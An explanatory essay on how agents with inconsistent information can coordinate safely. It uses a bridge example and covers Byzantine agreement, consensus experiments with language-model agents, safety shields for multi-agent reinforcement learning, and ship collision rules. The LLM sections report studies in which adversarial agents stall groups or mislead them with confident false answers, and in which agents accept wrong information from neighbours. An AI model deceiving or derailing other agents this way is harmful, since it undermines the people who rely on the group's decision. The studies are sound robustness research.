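Even a difference this small can lead the robots to different conclusions if the rule has a sharp threshold. Suppose a rule gives the bridge to eastbound robots when the river is at or below the mark, and to westbound robots when it is above. If E finishes at 39.97 and W at 40.03, both enter and they collide. More rounds make this less likely, but wherever the mark is set, two very close values can still fall on opposite sides of it.

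A better way of rounding the values would not solve the problem either. If one did, asynchronous robots could agree approximately and then round to the same decision, giving them the exact consensus that Fischer and colleagues proved impossible.

Approximate agreement without signatures also requires just as many agents. Lamport and colleagues prove this using generals who must attack within 10 minutes of one another. In terms of the river, suppose three robots, one of them faulty, could always finish within 1 centimetre of one another, and within 1 centimetre of an honest sender's reading. The sender could then use 30 to mean "open" and 50 to mean "closed":

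- A receiver that finishes at 31 or below chooses "open", and one at 49 or above chooses "closed".
- A receiver in between copies the other receiver's choice, or chooses "closed" if the other has not chosen either.

If three robots could guarantee approximate agreement when one is faulty, two honest receivers would never finish at opposite ends, so they would always make the same choice. That would be exact agreement, which the robots cannot guarantee in this case, so they cannot guarantee approximate agreement either.

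For a rule with a sharp threshold, the robots need to agree exactly on the number or on the decision. The oral-messages algorithm achieves this because the honest robots all calculate the median from the same list. They will all reach the same answer about whether the river is above 40, though that answer may be wrong.

### Agreement on a false reading

Suppose Y now sends 38 to everyone. The honest robots all have the list 38, 39, 40.5, 42, so they all calculate 39.75 and treat the bridge as open. The protocol has worked as designed, but the river is at 41, so every robot that enters breaks the rule.

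Lamport and colleagues accept this kind of outcome. A few traitors can tip a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case, they argue, neither decision could be called bad. This is reasonable for a choice between two battle plans but less convincing for the bridge, where one of the two decisions is wrong.

Robots can also agree on a false reading when none of them is Byzantine. If they all calibrate their sensors against the same gauge board, and the board reads 3 centimetres low, they will all put the river at about 38. Lamport and colleagues point out that a Byzantine agreement protocol can only ensure that every processor uses the same input. They recommend using several separate devices for an important input, but this helps only if the devices do not share an error.

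Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, analyses when agreement is enough. In one example, two agents are waiting for a moving object to reach a hand-off point. A estimates its arrival time from its distance and speed, while B estimates the time directly. Comparing their estimates tells them only how much the estimates differ.

Suppose the object will arrive at 12:00:30 and both agents expect it at 12:00:33. The difference between their estimates is zero, just as it would be if both were right. The error does not matter if they only have to act at the same time as each other, but if they have to act when the object arrives, both will be 3 seconds late.

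Mastrogiovanni proves that the agents can act together without further information, but need one more measurement to determine how far each estimate is from the true arrival time. For example, suppose the object always passes a landmark 10 seconds before it arrives. If A sees it pass the landmark at 12:00:20, A learns that its estimate is 3 seconds late. The agents already know that their estimates are equal, so this observation corrects both.

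If the task allows some error, a yes-or-no signal can be enough. For example, if A learns from the signal that its estimate is within 0.6 seconds of the true time, and A's and B's estimates differ by at most 0.3 seconds, then B's estimate is within 0.9 seconds of the true time.

The example is purely mathematical and assumes that the landmark's timing is known exactly, but the same reasoning applies to the river. E and W can compare readings and learn that the two differ by 3 centimetres, but not which is more accurate. They could find out how far off each sensor is by checking once against an accurate mark on the bridge pier.

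### Language models that talk their way to agreement

Agents built on language models can discuss a disputed fact in ordinary language. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how reliably such discussions end in agreement, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models from Alibaba.

Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one result over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when at least two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid consensus if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

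Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without Byzantine agents reached valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts. Ordinary code would succeed every time in a single round, because each agent could send its starting number to the others and then choose the lowest number.

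Some prompts warned that Byzantine agents might be present, although none were. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 75.4% of runs without this warning and 59.1% with it, and the runs with the warning took about twice as long. Warning agents about attackers can therefore make a vote less reliable when there is no attack.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one Byzantine agent greatly reduced the success rate. They mostly prevented the group from finishing and rarely led it to an invalid number. A classical protocol could have tolerated three of them, even if they had sent different messages to different agents, which the experiment did not allow.

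The stopping rule probably made matters worse. In a group of 12 with four Byzantine agents, if those four refused to vote to stop, the group could stop only if all eight honest agents voted to.

Larger models did much better on an easier task. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents, none of them faulty, to agree on 0 or 1 while exchanging messages only with their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in every run and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku in only 69%.

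These models are also well behind the current frontier. The task was easier, too, because the agents had no starting values. Either number was acceptable, so copies of the same model could succeed by all choosing the same default. Larger groups were harder to coordinate, and with 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to almost zero on this task and the benchmark's four others.

Grötschla and colleagues also found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong. This helps honest agents reach agreement, but it would also help a faulty agent mislead them.

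### Adding classical filters

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a method from classical consensus protocols could help. The experiment used a similar number game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. The Byzantine agents tried to split the group by proposing numbers near 0 or 50. To protect against f of them, a filter removed the f highest and f lowest proposals. Each honest agent then saw the rest and chose its next number.

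When every agent could communicate with every other, the filter raised the success rate to about 100%. It also worked when it assumed too many Byzantine agents. The following results come from 10 runs per case, with a filter that always assumed six:

| Byzantine agents present | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

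Without the filter, groups with six Byzantine agents failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The improvement with no Byzantine agents suggests that the filter does more than block attacks. Removing six proposals from each end of a list of 15 leaves only the middle three, so the models have little left to disagree about. Code that took the median might have done just as well.

The test also favoured the filter. The Byzantine agents had no information about it and proposed the kind of extreme numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler adversary could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. They also counted any shared number as a success, even if no honest agent had started with it. On a dense network in which some agents could not communicate directly, the filter made little difference, because the agents usually agreed without it.

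Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted the idea to answers that agents cannot simply sort from lowest to highest. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards up to F answers, the lowest-scoring of those below its own, then revises its answer using the rest.

They tried this with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Four honest agents worked with three adversarial ones, which sent a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. After six rounds, the honest agents' accuracy had fallen from 100% to 93%. With an earlier method that relied on each agent's stated confidence, it fell to 10%.

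Three adversaries out of seven is more than the classical limit allows. This does not contradict the theorem, because the method does not guarantee agreement, and the agents can check a mathematical answer for themselves. But E cannot check W's reading of 42 by reasoning, however capable its model is, because that requires another measurement of the river.

The honest GPT-5.6-sol agents started with every answer right, so they would have done better without any discussion. Discussion helped weaker agents in another of Lee and colleagues' tests, where agents running Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60% on a set of mathematics problems.

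The GPT-5.6-sol test measured correct answers, not whether a group could settle on one of several equally good values, so it gives little indication of how often agents built on current frontier models would time out in the number game.

### When to use discussion and when to use code

Ordinary code is well suited to running the vote on a fact such as the river level. Each agent gives its reading to a program, which exchanges readings with the other agents' programs, calculates the median and returns "open" or "closed". As long as the network and the number of faults stay within the assumed limits, the result has a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the wording of a prompt.

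Code also makes timing easier to control. According to *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, agents cannot guarantee consensus under even the mildest faults unless message delays and the agents' relative speeds are both limited. If a model has no time limit for answering, a protocol that waits for it in every round is asynchronous even on a perfect network.

Language models can still make the judgements that ordinary code cannot. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), some models write answers to a question and others score them on five criteria. Ordinary code ensures that all evaluators receive the same answers and scores, combines the scores in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones, and selects the best answer. The design assumes that most evaluators are honest.

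At the bridge, a model could estimate the water level from a camera image, or decide whether an ambiguous message from the operator cancels an earlier order. The code would then combine the agents' conclusions.

This still leaves the models' own mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* treats a wrong answer from a model as a crash fault, so that 2f + 1 agents are enough to outvote f wrong ones. But unlike a crashed agent, a mistaken one still votes. Even so, 2f + 1 agents are enough if one reliable program counts all the votes, or if every agent is certain to send the same vote to everyone. In either case, no more than f agents can make the same mistake, a limit that one foggy image could break if they all run the same model.

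Discussion can sometimes uncover such a mistake. W might mention that someone recalibrated its sensor that morning, and E might realise that its own is overdue. A median of the readings cannot take this into account. A designer could therefore let the agents talk for a fixed time, then have each submit a final reading and let the program decide. The program should also keep the readings from before the discussion, so that one persuasive but faulty agent cannot erase the evidence against it.

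## Limiting each agent to actions that are safe whatever the others believe

Voting on a fact takes several rounds of messages, and on a network with no limit on delay the vote may never finish. Robots can sometimes comply without voting if a designer gives each one a set of permitted actions, chosen so that every combination of the robots' permitted actions is safe. A robot that stays within its set doesn't need to know what the others have seen, heard or decided. The guard interval at the bridge works this way, since neither robot needs to know the time on the other's clock.

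### One shield for the whole group

A shield is a filter that blocks any agent action that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. Researchers mostly build shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, and without a shield would try dangerous actions too. Koenighofer et al. (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish pre-shielding, which offers the agent only safe actions, from post-shielding, which replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

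In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) use one central post-shield for a whole group of agents. It receives the joint state and the joint action, meaning the actions all the agents have chosen for the next step. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible. In their example, a blue and an orange agent stand side by side in a row of cells. Blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to move left, into blue's cell. The shield makes orange stay too, and gives it a small penalty so that it learns to avoid the move.

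Software computes such a shield in advance from a simplified model of the environment:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each joint action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until there are no new states to mark.
3. In each remaining state, permit the joint actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

The repetition in step 2 matters for vehicles with momentum. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge.

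A central shield needs every agent's observations and choices before any agent acts. The robots in the bridge example disagree because they can't share that much information instantly, so the designer has to split the shield into one for each robot.

### Splitting the shield at a contested cell

Suppose agents E and W stand in cells 2 and 4 of a row of five, and cell 3 is free. Each can step back, wait or enter cell 3. Of the nine joint actions, only the one in which both enter is unsafe, and a central shield would permit the other eight.

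No pair of separate sets can permit all eight. If E's set and W's set both include "enter", both robots may enter at once, so one of them has to give it up. If W does, the result is:

| | W steps back | W waits | W enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E steps back** | Permitted | Permitted | Safe but lost |
| **E waits** | Permitted | Permitted | Safe but lost |
| **E enters** | Permitted | Permitted | Collision |

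The split loses the two joint actions in which W enters and E stays out. A more cautious designer might permit only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does. Neither robot could then enter, and only four joint actions would remain.

The algorithm that Melcer and colleagues use finds the larger split. It starts from one joint action that the central shield permits, then tries to add further actions one at a time:

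1. Start with "wait" for both robots.
2. Try adding "step back" for E. The only new combination is that E steps back while W waits, which is safe, so E may step back.
3. Try adding "enter" for E. W can only wait at this point, so this is safe too.
4. Try adding "step back" for W. This is safe with all three of E's actions.
5. Try adding "enter" for W. This is safe if E waits or steps back, but not if E enters, so the algorithm rejects it.

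E now has right of way because the algorithm considered it before W. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order for each state so that the same agent does not always have to give way.

An agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state from its own observations, which is harder when that state depends on something the agents cannot see. Suppose several agents each control a valve, and water flows through an open valve only some of the time. An agent that sees no water coming from another agent's valve can't tell whether the valve is closed or open but dry. If these two cases lead to different shield states, the agents may lose track of the state and apply the wrong sets of actions. The algorithm therefore also rejects an action if adding it would mean that the same observation could lead to two different shield states.

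Melcer and colleagues tested the method on four grid maps where two agents had to swap places without colliding. Each agent had five actions, making 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of them and the split shield 22.07, a loss of about 5%. These averages include many positions where the agents are too far apart to collide, so the loss is greater near a contested cell.

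Neither shield allowed any collisions, while agents without a shield had up to 12.3 per 100 test episodes. Rewards were mostly similar, though on one map with random starting positions agents averaged 80.3 with the split shield and 88.4 with the central one.

### When each agent sees something different

In these tests, both agents saw the same safety-relevant facts, which were their relative positions. E and W often don't see the same facts. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the method to agents with different observations. An agent may then take an action only if its set includes that action in every state that fits what it observes, which risks leaving it with no permitted action.

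For example, suppose E and W must each press a left or a right button. They must press the same button in one state and opposite buttons in another, and only E can tell the states apart. If the designer has E always press left, W must press left in the first state and right in the second, so W has no action that is safe in both. If W always presses left instead, E can press left in the first state and right in the second, and the robots comply.

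The designer therefore has to choose the splits for all states together. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues turn the question into a satisfiability problem. A solver receives a set of true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet every constraint. For each state, the software first lists the splits to which no action can be added safely. It then uses two kinds of variable:

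c(q, d) is true if the solver chooses split d for state q, and p(i, o, a) is true if agent i may take action a when it observes o.

The constraints are:

- For each state q, the solver chooses one split d.
- If c(q, d) is true and split d leaves out action a for agent i, then p(i, o, a) is false for every observation o that agent i could have in state q.
- For each agent i and observation o, p(i, o, a) is true for at least one action a.

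Any solution gives a safe shield for each agent. If there is no solution, the designer can try again after letting agents remember their last few observations. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable set of shields exists, so this one sometimes reports failure even when there is one.

Remembering more helps in an extreme case from *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026). Two agents on a small grid must reach their targets, though they never see each other or notice any change. The designer writes a sequence of three safe positions for the pair, and software turns it into a local shield for each agent. Each shield uses its agent's own observations to track which stage of the sequence the group could be in. Both agents reach their targets without colliding, much as robots with perfect clocks could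 by following a timetable.

Yang and Yoshida also tested two general shields on random grids. The cautious one often makes agents stay where they are. The permissive one distinguishes between as many situations as the agents' observations allow. In the following results, agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles chose at random among their permitted actions:

| Agents | Sight radius in cells | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All agents reached their targets |
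|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A shield failure means that the shield could not offer an agent any action guaranteed to be safe. The absence of collisions is less reassuring in rows with many failures, because a real robot in that position would still have to do something.

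### Contracts between agents

Sometimes an agent has no safe action unless it can rely on another agent. For example, a car in the middle of a line cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) show that no separate shield exists for the middle car. They solve this by letting the middle car's shield assume that the car behind will not hit it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

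Using separate shields also saves computation. Even after Brorholt and colleagues simplified a three-car problem by reducing the largest permitted gap, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took 3 seconds. Their method requires a fixed order in which each agent relies only on earlier agents. Otherwise, two guarantees might depend on each other, with nothing to support either.

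Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents rely on one another in a circle. A contract contains one promise for each agent, and the software checks all the promises at once. It starts with every state and repeatedly removes those in which a promise is broken or the agents have no sets of actions certain to keep them within the remaining states. It certifies the contract if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the overall rule.

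One of the six simulated environments, Pressure Plate, has two doors that stay open only while agents called holders stand on plates. A third agent, the runner, has to pass through both doors to reach a goal. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary split shield has to allow for a holder walking away, so it never lets the runner through a door. If the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it through.

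Two other environments, a warehouse and a routing puzzle, also had no ordinary split shield for the chosen rule. In the remaining three, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using ordinary split shields, and their reward approached that of a team with central control. Adalat and colleagues plot reward rather than collision rates because the certificate already guarantees safety within the model.

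Finding contracts can require a long search. For a line of cars, the software considered 12,001 candidates and certified 22. For Pressure Plate, it considered only two candidates, so that result is weak evidence that software can discover useful promises by itself.

During training, a selection program tries the certified contracts and favours those that have recently earned the most reward. At the contested cell, one contract could have W promise to keep out and another could have E promise the same. The program can learn which contract is more useful, but neither restores all eight safe joint actions.

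The robots must also agree on which contract is in force. If E follows the contract in which W keeps out, while W follows the one in which E keeps out, both enter and collide. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by changing contracts only between training episodes, when the agents can synchronise. Robots that changed contracts while working would face the same problem that the late closure order caused.

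### Checking whether different beliefs lead to the same plan

Robots that communicate occasionally can keep all eight joint actions available. In *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues observe that robots with different beliefs may still prefer the same plan. They call two robots action consistent at a given time if and only if both select the same joint action. Each robot then carries out its own part of that action.

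Suppose E and W must decide which direction crosses the bridge first, and the longer queue should go. They last exchanged counts when six robots were waiting to go east and one to go west. Since then, each has seen only its own queue, and neither queue can have changed by more than two. For the other queue, each robot uses the old count. E checks the plan in three steps:

1. E sees five robots in its own queue and assumes there is still one in the other. It prefers eastbound first.
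2. E considers every count that W might now see, from zero to three. W still believes that six robots are waiting to go east, so W prefers eastbound first in every case.
3. E considers every count that W might think E sees, from four to eight, with one robot waiting to go west. Eastbound first is again best in every case.

E can now act without sending a message. W can run the same check and will get the same result. Three steps are enough, without endless reasoning about each other's beliefs, because the check covers every observation either robot might have made since their last exchange, and its result depends only on information they already share.

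If the last counts had been three and two, the check would fail, because W might now see four robots and prefer westbound first. The robots would then send each other their new counts and check again. Kundu and colleagues prove that this procedure always leads both robots to select the same joint action after a finite number of messages. That action is the best one given what each robot knows by then.

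The guarantee applies to two robots that have the same objective and know each other's past actions and sensor models. It also assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error. If a count could get lost, the robots might disagree about what information they share, and the coordinated attack problem would return.

The more often the check succeeds, the more communication the method saves. In the worst case, the robots send each other every observation they have made since the last exchange. The number of cases to check also grows quickly as steps pass between exchanges. With ten possible observations per step, each robot has 100,000 possible sequences for the other to consider after five steps.

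Kundu and colleagues offer a relaxed version that needs fewer messages because it requires only that enough of the likely observations favour the same action. In one of their examples, the robots send no messages and have a 20% chance of choosing different actions. That risk might be acceptable when robots are choosing where to search, but not when they are about to enter a one-lane bridge.

### What happens when the model is wrong

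A shield is only as reliable as the model it is built from. Melcer and colleagues report that their first several models of simple grid worlds all had subtle but serious errors. The model also determines what counts as a violation. Yang and Yoshida count a collision only if two agents end up in the same cell, so swapping cells does not count, though two agents that tried it on a one-lane bridge would collide.

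These grid models also move all agents simultaneously. A designer who used one for the bridge would have to add clock skew to the model, or the shield could allow the original crash.

The model must also account for sensor errors. In the flood example, E's sensor reads 39 although the river is above the 40-centimetre mark. If the model allows for errors of up to 3 centimetres, a river above the mark could produce any reading above 37, so the shield keeps a robot off the bridge whenever its sensor reads more than 37. E then stays off without hearing from W. The drawback is that robots may wait needlessly when the river is between 34 and 40. If the model allowed for errors of only 1 centimetre, the shield would let E drive onto the closed bridge. If the gauge might be Byzantine, no reading would be low enough to show that the bridge is safe.

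The model also includes the other agents' behaviour. A split shield works whatever they believe, but only if they stay within their own sets of allowed actions.

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents a way to learn a shield when the designer has neither a model nor a written safety rule. But the method is for settings where every agent sees the full state, so it does not help robots that have different information.

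### When waiting is a violation

If robots stop as soon as they are commanded to and nothing else moves, they can avoid collisions if they all wait, which gives the splitting algorithm a safe starting point. A rule that requires action may leave the algorithm with no safe starting point.

Melcer and colleagues tested such a rule in their 2024 study. In a task called Flashlight, two agents must move at every step, and standing still is a violation. They see only adjacent cells, except when one of them uses a flashlight, which then needs several steps to recharge. The earlier splitting algorithm could not produce a shield, but the satisfiability method could. Average rewards on a 6 × 6 grid were:

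| Steps to recharge | Split shield, no memory | Split shield, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The agents with split shields never broke the rules, but they earned much less when they could see each other less often. This loss was far greater than the 5% of joint actions lost in the earlier grid tests. Memory helped because an agent that had just seen the other agent knew roughly where the other agent could be for the next step or so.

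Agents cannot meet some duties to act without more information. If neither E nor W can tell whether they must press the same button or opposite ones, any fixed pair of choices is wrong in one of the two states, so no shield exists. A shield would exist if they were allowed to press nothing. A designer can write a default duty for doubtful cases into the rule, but the agents' defaults must also be safe in combination.

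A shield can enforce a deadline by treating its expiry as a violation, but it cannot enforce a rule that E must cross eventually, because E never breaks that rule at any particular moment, however long it waits. A guarantee that only prevents violations can therefore be of little use. In Yang and Yoshida's tests, the cautious shield prevented every collision but let both agents reach their targets in only about one run in twenty.

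Action consistency works better for duties to act, because the robots always select some joint action and exchange observations if they might otherwise select different joint actions. If E can see which state the buttons are in, it can tell W, but the message has to arrive before they must press. If neither robot can see the state, they may agree on the wrong pair of buttons and press them.

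## Writing rules that tolerate disagreement: the example of ships

A designer can change the rule so that agents who judge a situation differently still have compatible duties, whereas better clocks, votes and shields all change the agents. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) set compatible duties for ships, whose crews see an encounter from different places and may never speak to each other before they have to act.

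The drafters wrote the regulations for human readers, and Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, point to phrases such as "large enough" and "substantial action" that are hard to turn into code. But who has to do what depends mainly on geometry. When two engine-driven ships can see each other and risk colliding, five rules matter most:

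- Rule 13 (overtaking): a ship that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam, the line straight out from its side, must keep out of its way.
- Rule 14 (head-on): two ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard (right), so that each passes on the other's port (left) side.
- Rule 15 (crossing): the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead.
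- Rule 16 (give-way ship): a ship that must keep out of the way does so early and by a clear margin.
- Rule 17 (stand-on ship): the other ship keeps its course and speed, which makes it predictable.

### Two ships that both hold course

Suppose ship P is heading north at 10 knots, and ship Q is approaching it at 14 knots from behind and to the right. The line between overtaking and crossing is 112.5 degrees from P's bow, and Q is very close to that line.

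If Q is behind the line, it is overtaking and must keep clear. If Q is ahead of the line, the ships are crossing, and P must keep clear because Q is on P's starboard side. A difference of one degree can therefore change which ship must keep clear, and at one nautical mile, one degree is only 32 metres.

| | Q judges that they are crossing | Q judges that it is overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| **P judges that Q is overtaking** | Both hold course | Only Q keeps clear |
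| **P judges that they are crossing** | Only P keeps clear | Both keep clear |

In the top left case, each ship obeys the rules as it understands the encounter, and they collide.

The same uncertainty would do no harm if Q were on P's port side. Q would have to keep clear if it was overtaking, and also if the ships were crossing, because P would then be on Q's starboard side.

### In doubt, keep clear

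Rule 13 requires a ship that is in any doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is. So if Q is unsure, it keeps clear, whatever P has decided. Q is better placed to carry this duty because P is in front of it. At night, Q can also check whether it sees P's green sidelight or its white stern light, since the visible light changes from one to the other at the line where overtaking begins.

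Two other rules have similar clauses. A ship that may be meeting another head-on must assume that it is, and turn to starboard. Under Rule 7, a ship that is unsure whether there is any risk of collision must assume that there is.

The clause in Rule 13 covers only Q's doubt. If Q is certain that the ships are crossing and P is unsure, the rule does not specify which duty P should assume.

Rule 17 provides a second line of defence, in three stages:

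1. The stand-on ship keeps its course and speed.
2. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must act once the ships are so close that the other ship cannot prevent a collision alone.

If P and Q each think they are the stand-on ship, both eventually reach the third stage. They have some time to notice the problem, because on a collision course at these speeds they take about 9 minutes to close the last nautical mile.

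Rule 17 also says that in a crossing, the stand-on ship should if possible not turn to port for a ship on its own port side. Q believes it is the stand-on ship in a crossing, with P on its port side, so it should turn to starboard, away from P. But P believes that Q is overtaking, so this instruction does not apply to P, and a late turn to starboard would take P towards Q.

*COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a report from the Swedish Transport Administration's Sustainable Shipping programme, notes that a stand-on ship also has trouble determining when it must act. If it acts before it can reasonably assume that the other ship will not act, it is likely to share the blame for any collision.

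### Wrong without being in doubt

A doubt clause does not help a ship that is confident but wrong. An ocean current can cause such an error even if every instrument works. Weber and colleagues explain that the COLREGs use a ship's heading and its speed through the water, while many collision-avoidance systems use its course and speed over the ground.

A cross-current of half a knot pushes a 10-knot ship's track about 3 degrees away from its heading. Suppose Q is 114 degrees from P's bow, which makes Q the overtaking ship, and the current is pushing P to the right. Q mistakes P's track for P's heading, calculates an angle of 111 degrees, and judges that the ships are crossing. P knows its own heading and correctly judges that Q is overtaking, so each ship expects the other to give way and both hold course.

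If Q thinks its estimate has a standard error of half a degree, it will put the chance that it is overtaking at about 0.1%, which few people would call doubt. Q could have avoided the mistake by using the heading that P broadcasts, but more careful wording of Rule 13 would not have helped.

Rule 17 still applies here because it depends on what the other ship does, not on how sure either crew is. Q's crew can be certain that P has to keep clear and still see that P is not doing so.

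### How much doubt is enough?

A computer needs a definition of "any doubt". Hansen, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic COLREGs Evaluation for Safe Navigation under Uncertainty*, calculate a probability that a ship has to give way:

1. A tracking system estimates the other ship's position, course and speed, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. Software draws 100,000 possible versions of the encounter that fit those estimates.
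3. For each version, it works out how close the ships would come, which rule would apply and which ship would have to give way.
4. It multiplies the share of versions in which its own ship would have to give way by the share in which the ships would come within 150 metres of each other.

This was tested in three simulated encounters. In the first, another ship crosses from starboard and would in fact pass 177 metres away, just outside the limit. In the second, the other ship is half a degree outside the sector that counts as head-on, so the ship running the software should stand on. The third is the case of P and Q, seen from Q, which is half a degree on the crossing side of the line. The uncertainty level multiplies the assumed errors in the other ship's position, course and speed.

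| Uncertainty level | Starboard crossing | Head-on or crossing | Overtaking or crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.1% | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| 1 | 39.4% | 51.4% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 56.6% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 57.0% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

Hansen and colleagues consider a threshold of 5%, by analogy with statistical tests. The ship would then give way in 17 of the 18 cases. They also argue that the threshold should be below 25%, so that a ship gives way if there is a 50% risk of a close approach and two opposite duties are equally likely. They leave the final choice to whoever builds the system.

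Unless the threshold is very low, greater uncertainty can lead a ship to carry on when it would otherwise give way. In all three encounters, the probability of having to give way first rises with uncertainty and then falls, because most of the possible courses miss when the other ship could be going almost anywhere. In the first encounter, a ship with a threshold of 20% would, contrary to Rule 7, give way at level 1 but carry on at level 5, when it knows far less.

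A low threshold on both ships has a different drawback. At the lowest uncertainty level in the third encounter, there is about an 8% chance that Q is overtaking and a 92% chance that the ships are crossing. If both ships had these figures and used a 5% threshold, both would give way. This is usually safer than both holding course, but the ships turn towards each other if each tries to pass behind the other. Rule 13 avoids this by requiring only one ship to give way when in doubt.

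The calculation also doesn't protect a ship that assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate. Hansen and colleagues assume that tracking errors average out to zero, which rules out a constant error like the one the current causes. Their own method also uses the other ship's course over the ground.

### Same facts, different settings

Ships can also disagree about whether a rule applies even when they have the same information. Weber and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations with AIM, a program that the marine technology company Wärtsilä was developing to advise crews. They let it carry out its suggestions automatically, which was not its intended use. AIM acts if it predicts that another ship will enter a safety zone around its own ship within a set time. The operator chooses the zone and the time. The simulations had a calm sea, no current and almost no sensor error.

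In the overtaking tests, a container ship at 20 knots came up behind a tanker at 14.5 knots. The tanker should have kept its course and speed, but it never did, because the container ship's approach triggered the tanker's safety zone. In one test, the tanker's zone reached 2 nautical miles ahead and the container ship's only 0.37. Both ships repeatedly recalculated their routes and passed at close range.

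A crossing test went wrong in a similar way. The container ship had to give way, but its smaller zone made it switch between treating the tanker as dangerous and as harmless. When it finally turned to starboard, the turn triggered the tanker's larger zone, and the tanker turned to starboard too. The container ship then turned back to port and followed the tanker.

AIM also kept no record of the encounter that had led to its latest route. In a test with three ships, one ship calculated that it had to give way to a second. The second detected no conflict, because its new route already avoided all traffic. Both then changed course at about the same time and had to recalculate. Weber and colleagues warn that such a loop might never produce a solution.

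Head-on meetings in open water ended safely with every setting tested. Weber and colleagues expected this, because AIM's safety zone is narrower on the port side and so favours passing port to port. Rule 14 probably helped too, because it gives both ships the same duty, to turn to starboard, and neither has to work out which one should move. But the rule needs room to starboard. When there was shallow water on that side, one ship broke the rule by turning to port.

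Weber and colleagues then ran three-ship encounters that human crews had handled in an earlier study. In one of them, some ships used AIM and others used SHIPMAN, a simpler program from another developer. Some combinations of settings produced orderly tracks much like the crews', but others produced erratic ones. The crews' tracks were always orderly, even though people also interpret the rules differently. They compared the tracks by eye and did not measure collision rates, so the comparison cannot show how much safer the crews were. It does show that programs that seem reasonable alone can behave badly together.

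### Courts and regulators

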